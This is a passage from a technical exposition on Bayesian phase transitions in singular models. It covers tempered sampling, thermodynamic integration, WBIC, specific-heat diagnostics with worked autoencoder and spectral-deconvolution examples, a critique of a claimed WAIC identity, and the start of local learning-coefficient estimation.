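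The tempered curve is therefore closer to the expected-loss curve and shows less of the variation between datasets of 600 observations. Tempering also reduces the advantage the 5-gon gains by omitting whichever input adds least to the loss on a given dataset. Since that advantage is about 4 in log-odds with 600 fresh observations, the tempered crossing should come more than 100 observations earlier.

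In spectral deconvolution, the inverse temperature has a physical meaning. If the noise is Gaussian with precision $b$ (the reciprocal of its variance), the likelihood of $n$ measurements is

$$\left(\frac{b}{2\pi}\right)^{n/2} e^{-n\,b\,S(w)},$$

where $S(w)$ is half the mean squared residual. Each rung is thus the posterior of someone who assumes a particular noise level, and halving $b$ has the same effect on the parameters as halving the amount of data.

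Tokuda and colleagues followed the estimated peak positions along such a ladder for a synthetic spectrum with three peaks, sorting each sample's peaks by position to remove the arbitrary labels. At low precision, the distributions of the three positions overlap too much to tell which peak is which. The distributions separate as $b$ rises through an intermediate range, and their standard deviations then shrink steadily. When $b$ is set far too high, the distributions become so narrow that they can exclude the true position.

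### Thermodynamic integration

The same samples can give the free energy. Let $Z(\beta)$ be the integral of $e^{-\beta E(w)}\varphi(w)$. At $\beta = 0$ it is the integral of the prior, which is 1. Differentiating its logarithm gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\log Z(\beta) = \frac{-\int E\,e^{-\beta E}\varphi\,dw}{\int e^{-\beta E}\varphi\,dw} = -\langle E\rangle_\beta,$$

where $\langle E\rangle_\beta$ is the average energy at inverse temperature $\beta$. Integrating from 0 to 1 then yields

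$$F_n = -\log Z(1) = \int_0^1 \langle nL_n\rangle_\beta\,d\beta.$$

Samples from the posterior alone could not supply the divergence from the prior. Thermodynamic integration obtains it from the averages at the other temperatures.

The integral also reproduces the free energy formula. Within one phase, $\langle nL_n\rangle_\beta$ is about $nL_n(w_0) + \lambda/\beta$ once $\beta$ exceeds roughly $1/n$. The first term integrates to $nL_n(w_0)$ and the second to $\lambda\log n$. Every tenfold range of $\beta$ contributes equally to the second term, so at $n = 1{,}000$ a third of it comes from values of $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.01. A ladder with equal steps of 0.01 would cover that whole range in its first interval.

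In practice there are only finitely many rungs. The simplest estimate is the trapezoidal sum

$$F_n \approx \sum_{l=1}^{M-1}(\beta_{l+1}-\beta_l)\,\frac{\langle E\rangle_{\beta_l}+\langle E\rangle_{\beta_{l+1}}}{2},$$

which is biased because the average energy curves between rungs. For the term $\lambda/\beta$ on a geometric ladder, the sum is too high by about $\lambda(\log r)^3/6$ per interval. With $r = 1.18$ and $\lambda = 18$, that amounts to 1.2 nats over 88 intervals (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm, or a factor of 2.7 in the odds).

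A second formula has no such bias. The ratio of neighbouring normalising constants is exactly the average of $e^{-(\beta_{l+1}-\beta_l)E}$ at the hotter rung, so

$$F_n = -\sum_{l=1}^{M-1}\log\left\langle e^{-(\beta_{l+1}-\beta_l)E}\right\rangle_{\beta_l}.$$

This is exact for any spacing if the averages are exact. With finite samples, the energy distributions at neighbouring rungs still have to overlap, because the lowest energies at the hotter rung contribute most of each average.

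*Measuring free energy in parallel tempering Monte Carlo* (Wang, 2015) tested the second formula on three-dimensional spin glasses. Exchange Monte Carlo with 15 to 50 temperatures gave free energies within about one part in 10,000 of those from another sampler, population annealing, with 101 to 301 temperatures. That agreement is excellent for most purposes, but for a free energy of 10,000 nats it still allows a difference of 1 nat.

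A popular shortcut, Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), uses a single temperature. As *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) explains, the free energy equals the average energy at some unknown $\beta$, and WBIC uses $\beta = 1/\log n$. The error is of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is too large for measuring occupancy, and a transition makes it worse. For $n = 1{,}000$, WBIC samples the posterior at an effective sample size of 145, where the toy autoencoder should still favour the 5-gon. The formula for the 5-gon gives an average energy about 10 nats higher than the formula for the 6-gon, the phase that dominates at $\beta = 1$.

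### Counting peaks by free energy

Choosing the number of peaks by free energy uses the same calculation as comparing two phases. Another peak lowers the loss but raises the learning coefficient. Tokuda and colleagues found that the preferred number of peaks tends to rise with the assumed precision $b$, as it would with more data. The method fits peaks to the noise if $b$ is too high and misses real peaks if it is too low.

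They therefore chose $b$ and the number of peaks together by minimising the free energy. They obtained values between the sampled temperatures with the multiple histogram method, which combines the energies sampled at all temperatures into one estimate of how much prior volume lies at each energy. They ran 100,000 sweeps and discarded half of them, and every true parameter fell within two posterior standard deviations of its estimate.

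In *Bayesian Spectral Deconvolution of X-Ray Absorption Near Edge Structure*, Kashiwamura, Katakami and colleagues (2022) simulated a harder case, an X-ray absorption spectrum with 703 points, a step at the absorption edge, and five peaks on each side of it. The noise precision was 3,000, or a standard deviation of 0.018. Their ladders had one rung at $b = 0$ and the rest in geometric progression.

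| | Conventional model | Separate peaks above and below the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Priors on the peaks | Uniform, the same for all | Sharp peaks below the edge, broad ones above |
| Ladder for counting peaks | 120 rungs, ratio 1.132 | 92 rungs, ratio 1.18 |
| Preferred number of peaks | 12 | 5 below and 5 above |

The lowest non-zero rung has $nb \approx 1$ in both ladders, so the data barely influence it, and the highest is somewhat above the true precision. If all the parameters were well determined, the swap-rate formula would predict that 69% of exchanges succeed in the 12-peak conventional model and 62% in the other. Each replica ran for 60,000 steps of 50 Metropolis iterations, and Kashiwamura and colleagues discarded the first half.

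The conventional model may have favored 12 peaks because its uniform priors suit the spectrum poorly or because sampling was incomplete. In ten independent runs with the correct number of peaks, the conventional model converged more slowly, and replicas that have not yet reached the best fit make the estimated free energy too high. Longer runs of the 10-peak model, started at the true parameters, would distinguish between the two explanations.

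The second model's correct answer is less secure than it looks. Five peaks were clearly preferred below the edge, but above it four peaks were nearly as probable as five, so an error of 1 nat could reverse that choice. Tokuda and colleagues note that the preferred number also depends on the particular noise in the spectrum.

### Confining a chain to one phase

Thermodynamic integration can compare phases without any crossings between them. To do this, the researcher confines a set of replicas to the region $W_\alpha$ by rejecting every move that would leave it. Woodard and colleagues give the general construction. A confined chain samples the posterior restricted to the region, so the free energy calculation applies with one change: at $\beta = 0$ the integral is no longer 1 but the prior probability of the region, $\varphi(W_\alpha)$. Therefore

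$$F_\alpha = -\log\varphi(W_\alpha) + \int_0^1\langle nL_n\rangle_{\beta,\alpha}\,d\beta,$$

where the average includes only parameters in $W_\alpha$. The researcher can estimate the first term by drawing from the prior and counting how many draws fall in the region.

In the two-well example at $n = 122$, each well contains half of the flat prior, which adds 0.69 to its local free energy. The integral adds another 2.93 for each well, so both free energies are 3.62. Well A has the lower average energy on the hot rungs because its learning coefficient is lower, while well B does on the cold rungs because its loss is lower.

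This method needs regions that a program can enforce at every temperature. For the toy autoencoder, the number of corners and the signs of the biases would define such regions. The chains must also mix within each region, which may itself contain several phases. For example, a chain confined to parameters with six corners could still get stuck in an inferior hexagon.

Near the autoencoder's predicted critical size of 601, the formula of Chen and colleagues gives each polygon a local free energy of about 90. An error of 1 nat in either free energy, or about 1%, moves the estimated critical size by 55 observations. Errors common to both polygons cancel in the difference, so it helps to use the same temperature ladder for both.

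### When chains lag behind a jump in loss

Without confinement, the average energy drops sharply where the ladder crosses a transition. If the true crossing is at $\beta^*$ but the replicas stay in the high-loss phase A until a colder rung at $\beta'$, the integrand is too high between $\beta^*$ and $\beta'$. The resulting error in the free energy is approximately the log-odds of phase B against phase A at $\beta'$.

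For the toy autoencoder at $n = 4{,}000$, the free energy estimate would be 3.7 nats too high if the replicas left the 5-gon at $n\beta = 800$ instead of 601, and 67 nats too high if they never left. Wang found that both of his methods also overestimated the free energy when the runs were too short, probably because they had not found some of the low-energy states.

If the researcher starts the replicas in phase B at the cold end and then warms them, they may stay in B too long, which makes the integrand too low. Cooling and warming therefore give errors of opposite sign. If the two estimates agree within their sampling errors, lag probably did not affect either much, provided the runs included the right phases.

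Even when the replicas are perfectly equilibrated, the integration has an error if the rungs are too far apart. On a ladder with ratio 1.18, the trapezoidal sum can be wrong by about 1 nat at the autoencoder's transition, depending on where the jump falls between two rungs. Wang warns of this problem when the specific heat has several peaks and recommends the exponential average instead of the trapezoidal sum. Replicas also exchange less often across the jump. When the hotter replica is a typical 5-gon and the colder one a typical 6-gon, the exchange succeeds only about 14% of the time.

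### Phases that tempering cannot find

Tempering works when the hot replicas can find every important phase. Woodard and colleagues prove that its mixing time grows only polynomially with problem size if four conditions hold. The replicas must mix well within each mode at every temperature, and the hottest replica must move easily between modes. The distributions at neighbouring temperatures must overlap, and no mode may lose too much of its probability as the temperature rises. Their examples include mixtures of normal distributions with equal covariances.

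The theorem describes scaling and does not give a usable run length. For two modes and eight rungs, its lower bound on the spectral gap is less than 10⁻⁸ even under ideal conditions. More recently, *Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition* (2025) addresses how the computation required grows with dimension, the distance between modes and the required accuracy.

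The fourth condition causes the most trouble. Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering*, define the persistence of a region as its tempered probability divided by its probability at $\beta = 1$, capped at 1. They prove that if a region is hard to enter at cold temperatures and has exponentially small persistence at hot ones, tempering takes exponentially long, whatever the number and placement of the rungs.

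If a density in 20 dimensions has two normal peaks of equal mass, one half as wide as the other, tempering it by raising the whole density to the power $\beta$ changes the odds of the narrow peak against the broad one to $2^{-20(1-\beta)}$. These odds are about 1 in 1,000 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 1 in 260,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The hot replicas therefore seldom visit the narrow peak, and the cold ones cannot reach it from the broad one.

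Phases of a posterior can differ in the same way. With $m = n\beta$, the log-odds of a low-loss phase B against a simpler phase A are

$$|\Delta L|\,m - \Delta\lambda\log m - \Delta c.$$

The odds of B are lowest at $m = \Delta\lambda/|\Delta L|$, well before the transition. If $\Delta\lambda = 50$, $|\Delta L| = 0.05$ and $\Delta c = 0$, the two phases are equally probable at a sample size of about 9,100, but at an effective sample size of 1,000 the odds of B are $e^{-295}$. Even if the constant term raised the log odds by 200 nats, B would still be far too rare for any hot replica to find.

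The problem is mild when the differences in $\lambda$ are small. For the autoencoder, the same calculation without the constant gives minimum odds of about 1 in 140. Each additional peak in a spectrum fixes at most three more parameters and raises $\lambda$ by at most 3/2, so a solution with ten peaks can emerge through a series of small transitions. This may explain why tempering works so well for spectra. A phase with much higher $\lambda$ and no intermediate steps would be much harder to sample.

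This failure is dangerous because the run looks healthy. The hottest replica moves freely, neighbouring replicas exchange often, and standard diagnostics detect no problem. Woodard and colleagues warn that practitioners commonly take these signs as proof of good mixing.

A researcher who already knows about phase B can test for this failure by starting every replica in B and comparing the result with a run started in A. The hot replicas will soon leave B, and parameters that leave will not return. The comparison can expose the failure, but it does not show how much probability B should have.

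### Alternatives to exchange Monte Carlo

Population annealing starts with many draws from the prior and lowers the temperature in steps. At each step it resamples the draws with weights $e^{-(\beta'-\beta)E}$, which copies some and deletes others, and then updates the survivors with ordinary moves. A phase that gains probability therefore gains copies, even if no draw crosses between phases at low temperature. The average weight at each step also gives that step's contribution to the free energy.

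Machta and Ellis (2011), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Rough Free Energy Landscapes*, compare population annealing with exchange Monte Carlo on a model with two wells. For large systems, population annealing approaches the right answer faster at first, but its systematic error falls only in inverse proportion to the population size. The error of exchange Monte Carlo falls exponentially with run length and eventually becomes smaller. They also show that population annealing's systematic error in the free energy is about half the variance between repeated runs, so repeated runs can be used to estimate it.

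Their comparison doesn't test a phase that nearly vanishes at high temperatures. Both wells have probability 1/2 at the temperature where crossings stop, and the deeper one only gains probability as cooling continues. In the example with 20 dimensions, a population of one million would have about four members in the narrow peak at $\beta = 0.1$, and a 2% chance of having none. If it had none, the later steps would have no members there to copy, and repeated runs that all missed the peak would still agree closely.

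Sequential exchange Monte Carlo, which Nabika and colleagues propose, also works from hot to cold. At each new temperature, it runs a chain that exchanges parameters with stored samples from the previous temperature. It uses those samples to choose the next temperature and keep the swap rate constant, so users don't need to design a temperature ladder in advance.

Nabika and colleagues compared free energy errors over 100 runs on an artificial distribution with two wells. Their method was usually more accurate than non-reversible parallel tempering when the other parameters were uncorrelated or moderately correlated, but less accurate when the correlation was 0.9. On spectra with three and ten peaks, it did better with few samples. The two wells have almost the same width, so neither disappears at high temperatures. If the stored samples miss a phase, the chain at the next temperature can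 find it only through its own local moves.

Nested sampling replaces temperature with a falling limit on the loss. It keeps a set of points drawn from the prior, repeatedly removes the point with the highest loss, and replaces it with a new draw from the prior with a lower loss. Because the remaining prior volume shrinks by a predictable factor each time, the removed points give the free energy. The method passes through intermediate losses that a tempered posterior skips at a transition, so it avoids the jump in average energy. But it can miss a narrow phase unless at least one surviving point already lies there when the loss limit cuts that phase off from the rest. If the phase then occupies one part in a million of the remaining volume, the method needs about a million points.

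Bridge sampling estimates the ratio of two normalising constants from samples of both distributions. Tokuda and colleagues use the name for the product of ratios along their ladder, but the method can also connect two phases directly. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the unnormalised posterior densities in the two regions, after a change of variables that places one on top of the other. For any suitable weighting function $h$,

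$$\frac{Z_A}{Z_B} = \frac{\langle q_A h\rangle_B}{\langle q_B h\rangle_A},$$

where each average uses samples from the phase in its subscript. Frozen chains can supply those samples, so it doesn't matter whether either phase survives at hot temperatures.

The difficulty is finding a change of variables that makes the two densities overlap. Shifting and rescaling may be enough for two regular phases with the same number of well-determined directions. The 5-gon and the 6-gon have different numbers of these directions because the 5-gon has an idle arrow and bias. If the densities overlapped poorly, a few samples would dominate the averages and make the ratio unreliable. Confined thermodynamic integration avoids the change of variables but requires a separate ladder for each phase.

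## Regression as data accumulate: learning coefficients and specific heat

Thermodynamic integration uses the average loss of the samples drawn at each temperature. The spread of those losses gives the specific heat, which physicists use to locate phase transitions because it rises where two phases of different energy coexist. Within a single phase, the average and the spread both estimate the learning coefficient $\lambda$, so one run provides two estimates. If they disagree, at least one may be unreliable.

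### Two estimates from one set of samples

Let $w_\alpha$ be the parameter with the lowest loss in a phase, and define the scaled excess loss of a sample as

$$t = \beta n\,[L_n(w) - L_n(w_\alpha)].$$

Within one phase, $t$ follows the gamma distribution behind the swap-rate formula, with mean $\lambda$. Its second moment is

$$\langle t^2\rangle = \frac{\Gamma(\lambda+2)}{\Gamma(\lambda)} = \lambda(\lambda+1),$$

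and subtracting $\lambda^2$ gives a variance of $\lambda$, the same as the mean.

The mean gives a more precise estimate of $\lambda$ than the variance. For the 6-gon of the toy autoencoder, where $\lambda = 8.5$, 400 independent draws give a standard error of 0.15 for the mean and 0.7 for the variance. But computing the mean requires the reference loss $L_n(w_\alpha)$, and at $n = 600$ an error of 0.001 in the reference shifts the estimate by 0.6. Adding a constant to every loss leaves the variance unchanged, so it can be computed without the reference.

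The choice of reference also matters in principle. In a regular, correct model with $d$ parameters, $nL_n$ is lower at the best fit than at the true parameter, by $d/2$ on average. At $\beta = 1$, the posterior mean of $nL_n$ is above its value at the best fit by the same average amount, so the excess measured from the true parameter is zero on average. Measuring from the best fit solves the problem in regular models but not in singular ones, where, as *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) points out, the best fit can beat the optimal parameter by much more than $d/2$.

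### The peak where two phases coexist

Suppose phase A holds a share $p$ of the posterior and phase B holds the rest. Write $E = nL_n(w)$ for the energy, $E_A$ and $E_B$ for its average in each phase, and $V_A$ and $V_B$ for its variance. At $\beta = 1$ the specific heat is the variance over both phases together:

$$C = pV_A + (1-p)V_B + p(1-p)(E_A - E_B)^2.$$

The last term indicates coexistence. For the 5-gon and 6-gon at the predicted critical sample size of 601, the gap in average energy is $601 \times 0.02055 - 1.5 = 10.85$. If the two phases are equally occupied, this gap adds $10.85^2/4 = 29.4$ to the average variance of 7.75, so the specific heat is about 37, compared with 7 in one phase alone and 8.5 in the other.

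The state of the sampler affects the two estimates of $\lambda$ differently. In this table, the mean estimate uses the 6-gon's loss as its reference.

| State of the chains | Mean estimate | Variance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All in the 6-gon, $n = 601$ | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| All in the 5-gon, $n = 601$ | 19.4 | 7 |
| Half in each, $n = 601$ | 13.9 | 37 |
| All frozen in the 5+-gon, $n = 4{,}000$ | 63 | 8.5 |

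If the variance is much larger than the mean estimate, the samples probably come from two phases. If the mean estimate is much larger, the chain is in a phase with higher loss than the reference. A researcher can therefore use the mean to detect a frozen chain, but only if they already know of a better phase. They cannot detect it from the variance, because a frozen chain has the variance of its own phase and shows no peak at any sample size.

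Pooling several frozen chains can create a false peak. If five of six chains were in the 5+-gon at $n = 4{,}000$ and one was in the 6-gon, the variance of the pooled samples would be about 420, although each chain alone would have a variance near 8.5. This false signal grows as $n^2$ while the split stays fixed, whereas a real peak falls again once one phase takes over.

A researcher with samples at several temperatures can also use an exact identity. Differentiating the average energy gives

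$$-\frac{d}{d\beta}\langle E\rangle_\beta = \langle E^2\rangle_\beta - \langle E\rangle_\beta^2,$$

so the rate at which the average energy falls must match the variance at that temperature. Suppose the temperatures have a ratio of 1.18, and the replicas stay in the 5-gon until the rung at $n\beta = 800$, where all of them are in the 6-gon. The drop in average energy between these two rungs implies a $\lambda$ of about 90, while the variances at the two rungs are 7 and 8.5. In equilibrium the drop and the variances would agree.

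The specific heat can peak after the critical sample size, because the energy gap widens as $n$ grows. For the autoencoder the delay is small, with the maximum near $n = 625$. In the one-parameter example with two wells, the two phases are equally probable at $n = 122$, where the specific heat is 0.61. It reaches its maximum of about 1.6 near $n = 335$, when well A holds 13% of the posterior. The peak is close to the critical sample size only if the occupancies change much faster than the energy gap does.

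### Overlapping peaks in a spectrum

Tokuda, Nagata and Okada (2020) used the sum-of-peaks model from spectroscopy to track how the specific heat changes as data improve, over a wide range of noise levels. They first titled the paper *Emergent limits of an indirect measurement from phase transitions of inference* and later retitled it *Intrinsic regularization effect in Bayesian nonlinear regression scaled by observed data*.

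They take $n$ measurements at evenly spaced points, a distance $\Delta x$ apart, with noise of precision $b$. Apart from random variation between datasets, the posterior over the peak parameters depends on the data only through

$$b' = \frac{b}{\Delta x}.$$

Over a fixed interval, $\Delta x$ is inversely proportional to $n$ for large $n$, so one axis covers both the amount and the quality of the data.

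Their Bayes specific heat is

$$C_n = \left(\frac{nb}{2}\right)^2\left(\langle S_n^2\rangle - \langle S_n\rangle^2\right),$$

where $S_n$ is the mean squared error of the fitted curve. Since $nbS_n/2$ is the negative log-likelihood plus a constant, this is the variance of the energy at $\beta = 1$. To remove the variation between datasets, Tokuda and colleagues replaced the sum over noisy measurements with the integrated squared difference between the fitted curve and the true one. They call the resulting specific heat $\Lambda$. They computed it by exchange Monte Carlo with 400 values of $b'$, from zero to $10^{11}$, and 100,000 sweeps after burn-in.

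In the simplest case, the truth and the model are both a single peak. At low $b'$ the posterior resembles the prior and $\Lambda$ is near zero. At high $b'$ the data determine the peak's height, position and width, and $\Lambda$ is near 3/2, half the number of parameters. In between, $\Lambda$ has a maximum around the value of $b'$ at which the free energy of a model with one peak falls below that of a model with none.

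The second case has two true peaks of height 5, centred at $-0.25$ and $0.25$. Each has a standard deviation of 0.32, so their sum looks like a single peak.

| Data | Preferred number of peaks | $\Lambda$ in the two-peak model |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy | 0 | near 0 |
| Moderately noisy | 1 | near 1.5 |
| Precise | 2 | near 3 |

The two-peak model has a maximum in $\Lambda$ at each change. On the middle plateau it has six parameters but a specific heat of only 1.5, the same as a model with one peak. The second peak can be undetectable because it coincides with the first or has zero height. Tokuda and colleagues note that it can also be so narrow or so far away that it contributes nothing at any measured point. This probably explains the value of 1.5, because all three parameters of a peak outside the measured range can change without affecting the fit.

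The closer the true peaks are, the larger the $b'$ needed to resolve them, and if they coincide the second transition disappears. When they are far apart, the two maxima of $\Lambda$ merge, and the two-peak model goes from resolving neither peak to resolving both in a single transition. Even then, a comparison of models with different numbers of peaks can still favour a single peak over a range of $b'$. The number of peaks with the lowest free energy is therefore related to the phase of a model with a fixed number of peaks, but the two need not change at the same $b'$.

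All these curves describe noise-free targets. Tokuda and colleagues also computed $C_n$ for 100 simulated datasets of 101 measurements each. Its average agreed with $\Lambda$ in several cases, including the two-peak model fitted to precise data from two peaks. In other cases, it rose above $\Lambda$ once the assumed precision reached the true precision and kept growing roughly as $\sqrt{b}$. Their theory guarantees agreement only when the assumed precision is lower than the true precision by a factor of about $\log n$. So at $\beta = 1$, a rising specific heat can come from random variation in the data rather than a change of phase.

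### Estimates at a lower temperature

WBIC, which estimates the free energy by sampling at a single temperature, also reduces the inverse temperature by a factor of $\log n$. At $\beta = 1/\log n$, the average energy is approximately $nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n$, which matches the two leading terms of the free energy. Watanabe proves that only one inverse temperature gives the free energy exactly, and that it approaches $1/\log n$ as $n$ grows. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) calls finding the exact value for a given dataset challenging.

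WBIC differs from the free energy by a random error and, in some models, a bias. For a correct model, Watanabe bounds the standard deviation of the leading random error by $\sqrt{\lambda\log n/2}$, or 5.4 nats for $\lambda = 8.5$ and $n = 1{,}000$. This leading error vanishes in regular models. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) shows that the free energy contains a term $-(m-1)\log\log n$, where $m$ is the multiplicity, and that the expected WBIC lacks it. For $m = 2$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the expected WBIC is therefore about 1.9 nats too high, apart from bounded terms.

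To estimate $\lambda$ itself without a reference loss, Watanabe uses two inverse temperatures, both proportional to $1/\log n$:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\langle E\rangle_{\beta_1} - \langle E\rangle_{\beta_2}}{1/\beta_1 - 1/\beta_2}.$$

The unknown $nL_n(w_0)$ cancels in the numerator. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) applies the same idea to neural networks by fitting a straight line to the average energies at five inverse temperatures, centred on $1/\log 20{,}000$, or about 0.1. With five points, one can also check whether the relation is linear, as it should be within one phase. Other researchers apply such estimators to chains held close to a single trained network.

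As the two temperatures converge, the slope approaches $\beta^2$ times the variance of the energy. In *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, Toru Imai proposes this quantity at $\beta = 1/\log n$ as an estimator of $\lambda$ and compares it with the others. He simulated 1,000 datasets from a single normal distribution at each sample size and fitted a mixture of two normals to each dataset. The exact $\lambda$ in this case is 0.75. The table gives the average estimate, with the standard deviation between datasets in parentheses.

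| Estimator | $n = 50$ | $n = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at $\beta = 1/\log n$ | 0.835 (0.138) | 0.764 (0.139) |
| Variance at $\beta = 1$ | 0.866 (0.205) | 0.786 (0.272) |
| Slope, temperatures a factor of 2 apart | 0.863 (0.154) | 0.777 (0.137) |
| Slope, temperatures a factor of 1.1 apart | 0.841 (1.023) | 0.798 (0.887) |

The slope is extremely noisy when the temperatures are close, because it is a small, uncertain difference divided by another small number. When $n = 1{,}000$, the variance at the lower $\beta$ has half the spread of the variance at $\beta = 1$. Imai explains the larger bias at $\beta = 1$ with Watanabe's result that the average variance there tends to $\lambda + \nu'(1)$. Here $\nu'$ is the derivative of the singular fluctuation $\nu(\beta)$, which is $\beta/2$ times the sum of the posterior variances of the individual observations' log-likelihoods, averaged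 over datasets.

Imai also tested a slope estimate that takes less computation, reweighting one chain's samples to approximate samples at the second temperature. With temperatures a factor of 1.1 apart, it averaged 1.544 at $n = 50$. An implementation error is a more likely cause of this bias than the approximation, which is Imai's suggested explanation. The reweighting formula is exact for unlimited samples, and for such close temperatures it should nearly reproduce the variance estimate of 0.835 from the same chain.

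### A transition at the wrong sample size

WBIC's effective sample size is $n/\log n$, or about 145 at $n = 1{,}000$. The autoencoder's transition at 601 therefore appears in WBIC only at $n = 5{,}135$, where $n/\log n = 601$.

Plotted against $n$, the variance estimate at this temperature therefore has a plateau at the 5-gon's value of 7, a peak near $n = 5{,}400$, and a plateau at 8.5. The samples correctly describe the tempered posterior, but the ordinary posterior changed phase more than 4,500 observations earlier. The delay is a factor of $\log n$, so it grows with $n$. A transition at 10,000 would appear near 117,000. Plotting the estimates against $n\beta$ instead of $n$ removes most of the error.

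The mean estimate is even easier to misread. With the 6-gon's loss as the reference, it is $(\mathrm{WBIC} - nL_n(w_0))/\log n$, which comes to about 10 at $n = 1{,}000$. It then climbs to 16 near $n = 4{,}100$ and falls to 8.5 after the transition. Neither 10 nor 16 is the learning coefficient of any phase involved. The climb comes from the 5-gon's higher loss, which adds $0.02055\,n/\log n$ to the estimate, yet on a plot it looks like a model that is steadily becoming more complex. (These figures include only the 5-gon and the 6-gon. At effective sizes below 400, other phases also hold part of the posterior.)

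A slope estimate averages over a range of effective sample sizes, and any transition in that range inflates it. At $n = 1{,}000$, a slope estimated between $\beta = 1/\log n$ and $2/\log n$ covers effective sizes from 145 to 290.

### Is WAIC twice the specific heat?

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), also due to Watanabe, estimates how well a model will predict new data. It adds to the training loss a complexity term, $p_{\mathrm{WAIC}}/n$, where

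$$p_{\mathrm{WAIC}} = \sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}[\log p(x_i|w)]$$

and the variance is over the posterior. Plummer (2025), in *Thermodynamic Characterizations of Singular Bayesian Models*, claims that $p_{\mathrm{WAIC}}$ is exactly twice the specific heat at $\beta = 1$. If so, software that already reports WAIC would provide the specific heat for free.

The definitions do not support the claim. The specific heat is the variance of the summed log-likelihood,

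$$C = \mathrm{Var}\left[\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(x_i|w)\right],$$

which equals the sum of the separate variances plus all the covariances between observations. Plummer's proof sets the variance of the sum equal to the sum of the variances. That would require the covariances to add up to zero, and in general they do not, because every term depends on the same $w$. The proof then attributes a remaining factor of 1/2 to normalisation.

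A normal model with unknown mean, variance 1 and a flat prior makes the difference explicit. The posterior for the mean is normal with variance $1/n$, and the specific heat is exactly 1/2 for any dataset. If $s^2$ is the average squared deviation of the data from their mean,

$$p_{\mathrm{WAIC}} = s^2 + \frac{1}{2n}.$$

The claimed ratio of 2 holds when the data's true variance is 1, where $p_{\mathrm{WAIC}}$ is close to 1, but at variance 4 $p_{\mathrm{WAIC}}$ is about 4 and the ratio is 8. In general, the average of $p_{\mathrm{WAIC}}$ tends to $2\nu(1)$ and the average specific heat to $\lambda + \nu'(1)$. The claim therefore holds only if $\nu(1) = \lambda + \nu'(1)$, which is true of regular, correct models but not of singular models in general.

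Plummer also reports an experiment in which the ratio of $p_{\mathrm{WAIC}}$ to twice the estimated fluctuation stays close to 1 in three singular models. The ratio would be 1 for any model and any set of samples, even from a chain that had not converged, because the paper defines the fluctuation as half the sum of variances that makes up $p_{\mathrm{WAIC}}$ and computes both from the same samples.

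Another of Plummer's experiments is more useful for studying phases, though not in the way the paper suggests. The model has two equivalent branches, $\mu > 0$ and $\mu < 0$. Entropy measures how evenly the samples divide between them, and equals $\log 2 = 0.693$ for an even split. It is 0.692 or 0.693 up to $n = 200$ and falls to 0.562 at $n = 1{,}000$. Plummer interprets such a fall as a sign that the posterior has selected a branch.

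If the branches are exact copies and the prior treats them alike, each holds half of the posterior at every sample size. An entropy of 0.562 corresponds to a 25% to 75% split, which four frozen chains would produce if one were in one branch and three in the other. The paper does not specify the number of chains in this run, so this is only the most likely explanation. The estimated fluctuation is 0.48 at both $n = 200$ and $n = 1{,}000$, so it does not reveal the problem. Two branches with the same loss have no energy gap, so neither a real change in their occupancies nor a frozen chain would affect the specific heat.

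### Reading a curve of estimates against sample size

A plateau indicates that the samples come from one phase, or from several with nearly equal energy. The sampled phase may not hold most of the posterior, and the plateau doesn't always identify it. For example, the 5+-gon and the 6-gon both have a learning coefficient of 8.5, and only their losses distinguish them.

A step from one plateau to another, with a peak between them, is good evidence of a transition to a more complex phase if chains started in both phases give the same curve. Small steps take long runs to detect, and the variance estimate needs about 600 independent draws in each phase to separate 7 from 8.5 by two standard errors. A rise in only the mean estimate suggests that the reference loss belongs to a phase the chain has not reached. A steady rise in the variance at $\beta = 1$ may be the noise effect that Tokuda and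 colleagues observed, and repeating the calculation at a lower $\beta$ can test for this.

The height of a peak provides a further check. At the critical sample size, the local free energy formula gives an energy gap of $\Delta\lambda(\log n - 1) + \Delta c$, and the peak should rise above the surrounding plateaus by about a quarter of the square of this gap. A much higher peak suggests pooled frozen chains. A low peak is harder to interpret, since a small difference in $\lambda$ or too few crossings could cause it.

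The error bars have to include variation between datasets, which longer chains cannot reduce. In Imai's simulations, the standard deviation between datasets was 0.14 at both $n = 50$ and $n = 1{,}000$, nearly a fifth of $\lambda$. Averaging over 100 datasets reduced this to 0.013 but did not change the bias. The energy variance should be computed within each dataset and then averaged, because pooling energies from different datasets adds variance from the differences in their minimum loss.

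Averaging over datasets also flattens the specific-heat peak. For the autoencoder near $n = 600$, the log-odds of the two polygons have a standard deviation of about 4.2 across datasets if the 5-gon always omits the same input. Most datasets therefore strongly favour one polygon at the average critical size. The average specific heat there is about 18 instead of 37, and the peak spreads over several hundred observations. Plotting each dataset's curve separately preserves the individual peaks, which are taller and narrower and occur at different sample sizes.

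## Deep linear networks and transformers: local estimates of the learning coefficient

The estimators in the last section average the loss over the whole tempered posterior, so the chain has to visit every important phase. In a network with millions of parameters, no researcher can check that it does. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the learning coefficient at one chosen parameter, usually the end point of ordinary training, by starting a chain there and keeping it close by. Freezing isn't a problem for this method, because the chain is meant to stay in its phase.

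### A chain tied to one point

Call the chosen parameter the centre, $w^*$. The chain samples from

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right\}.$$

The second term replaces the prior with a Gaussian pull of strength $\gamma$ towards the centre. Lau and colleagues set $\beta = 1/\log n$, as in WBIC, and estimate the learning coefficient as

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\langle L_n(w)\rangle - L_n(w^*)\right],$$

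where the average is over the samples. With 1,000 observations $n\beta$ is 145, so if the sampled losses average 0.048 above the loss at the centre, the estimate is 7.

SGLD supplies the samples. If $L_m$ is the average loss on a minibatch of $m$ observations and $\eta_t$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, each step is

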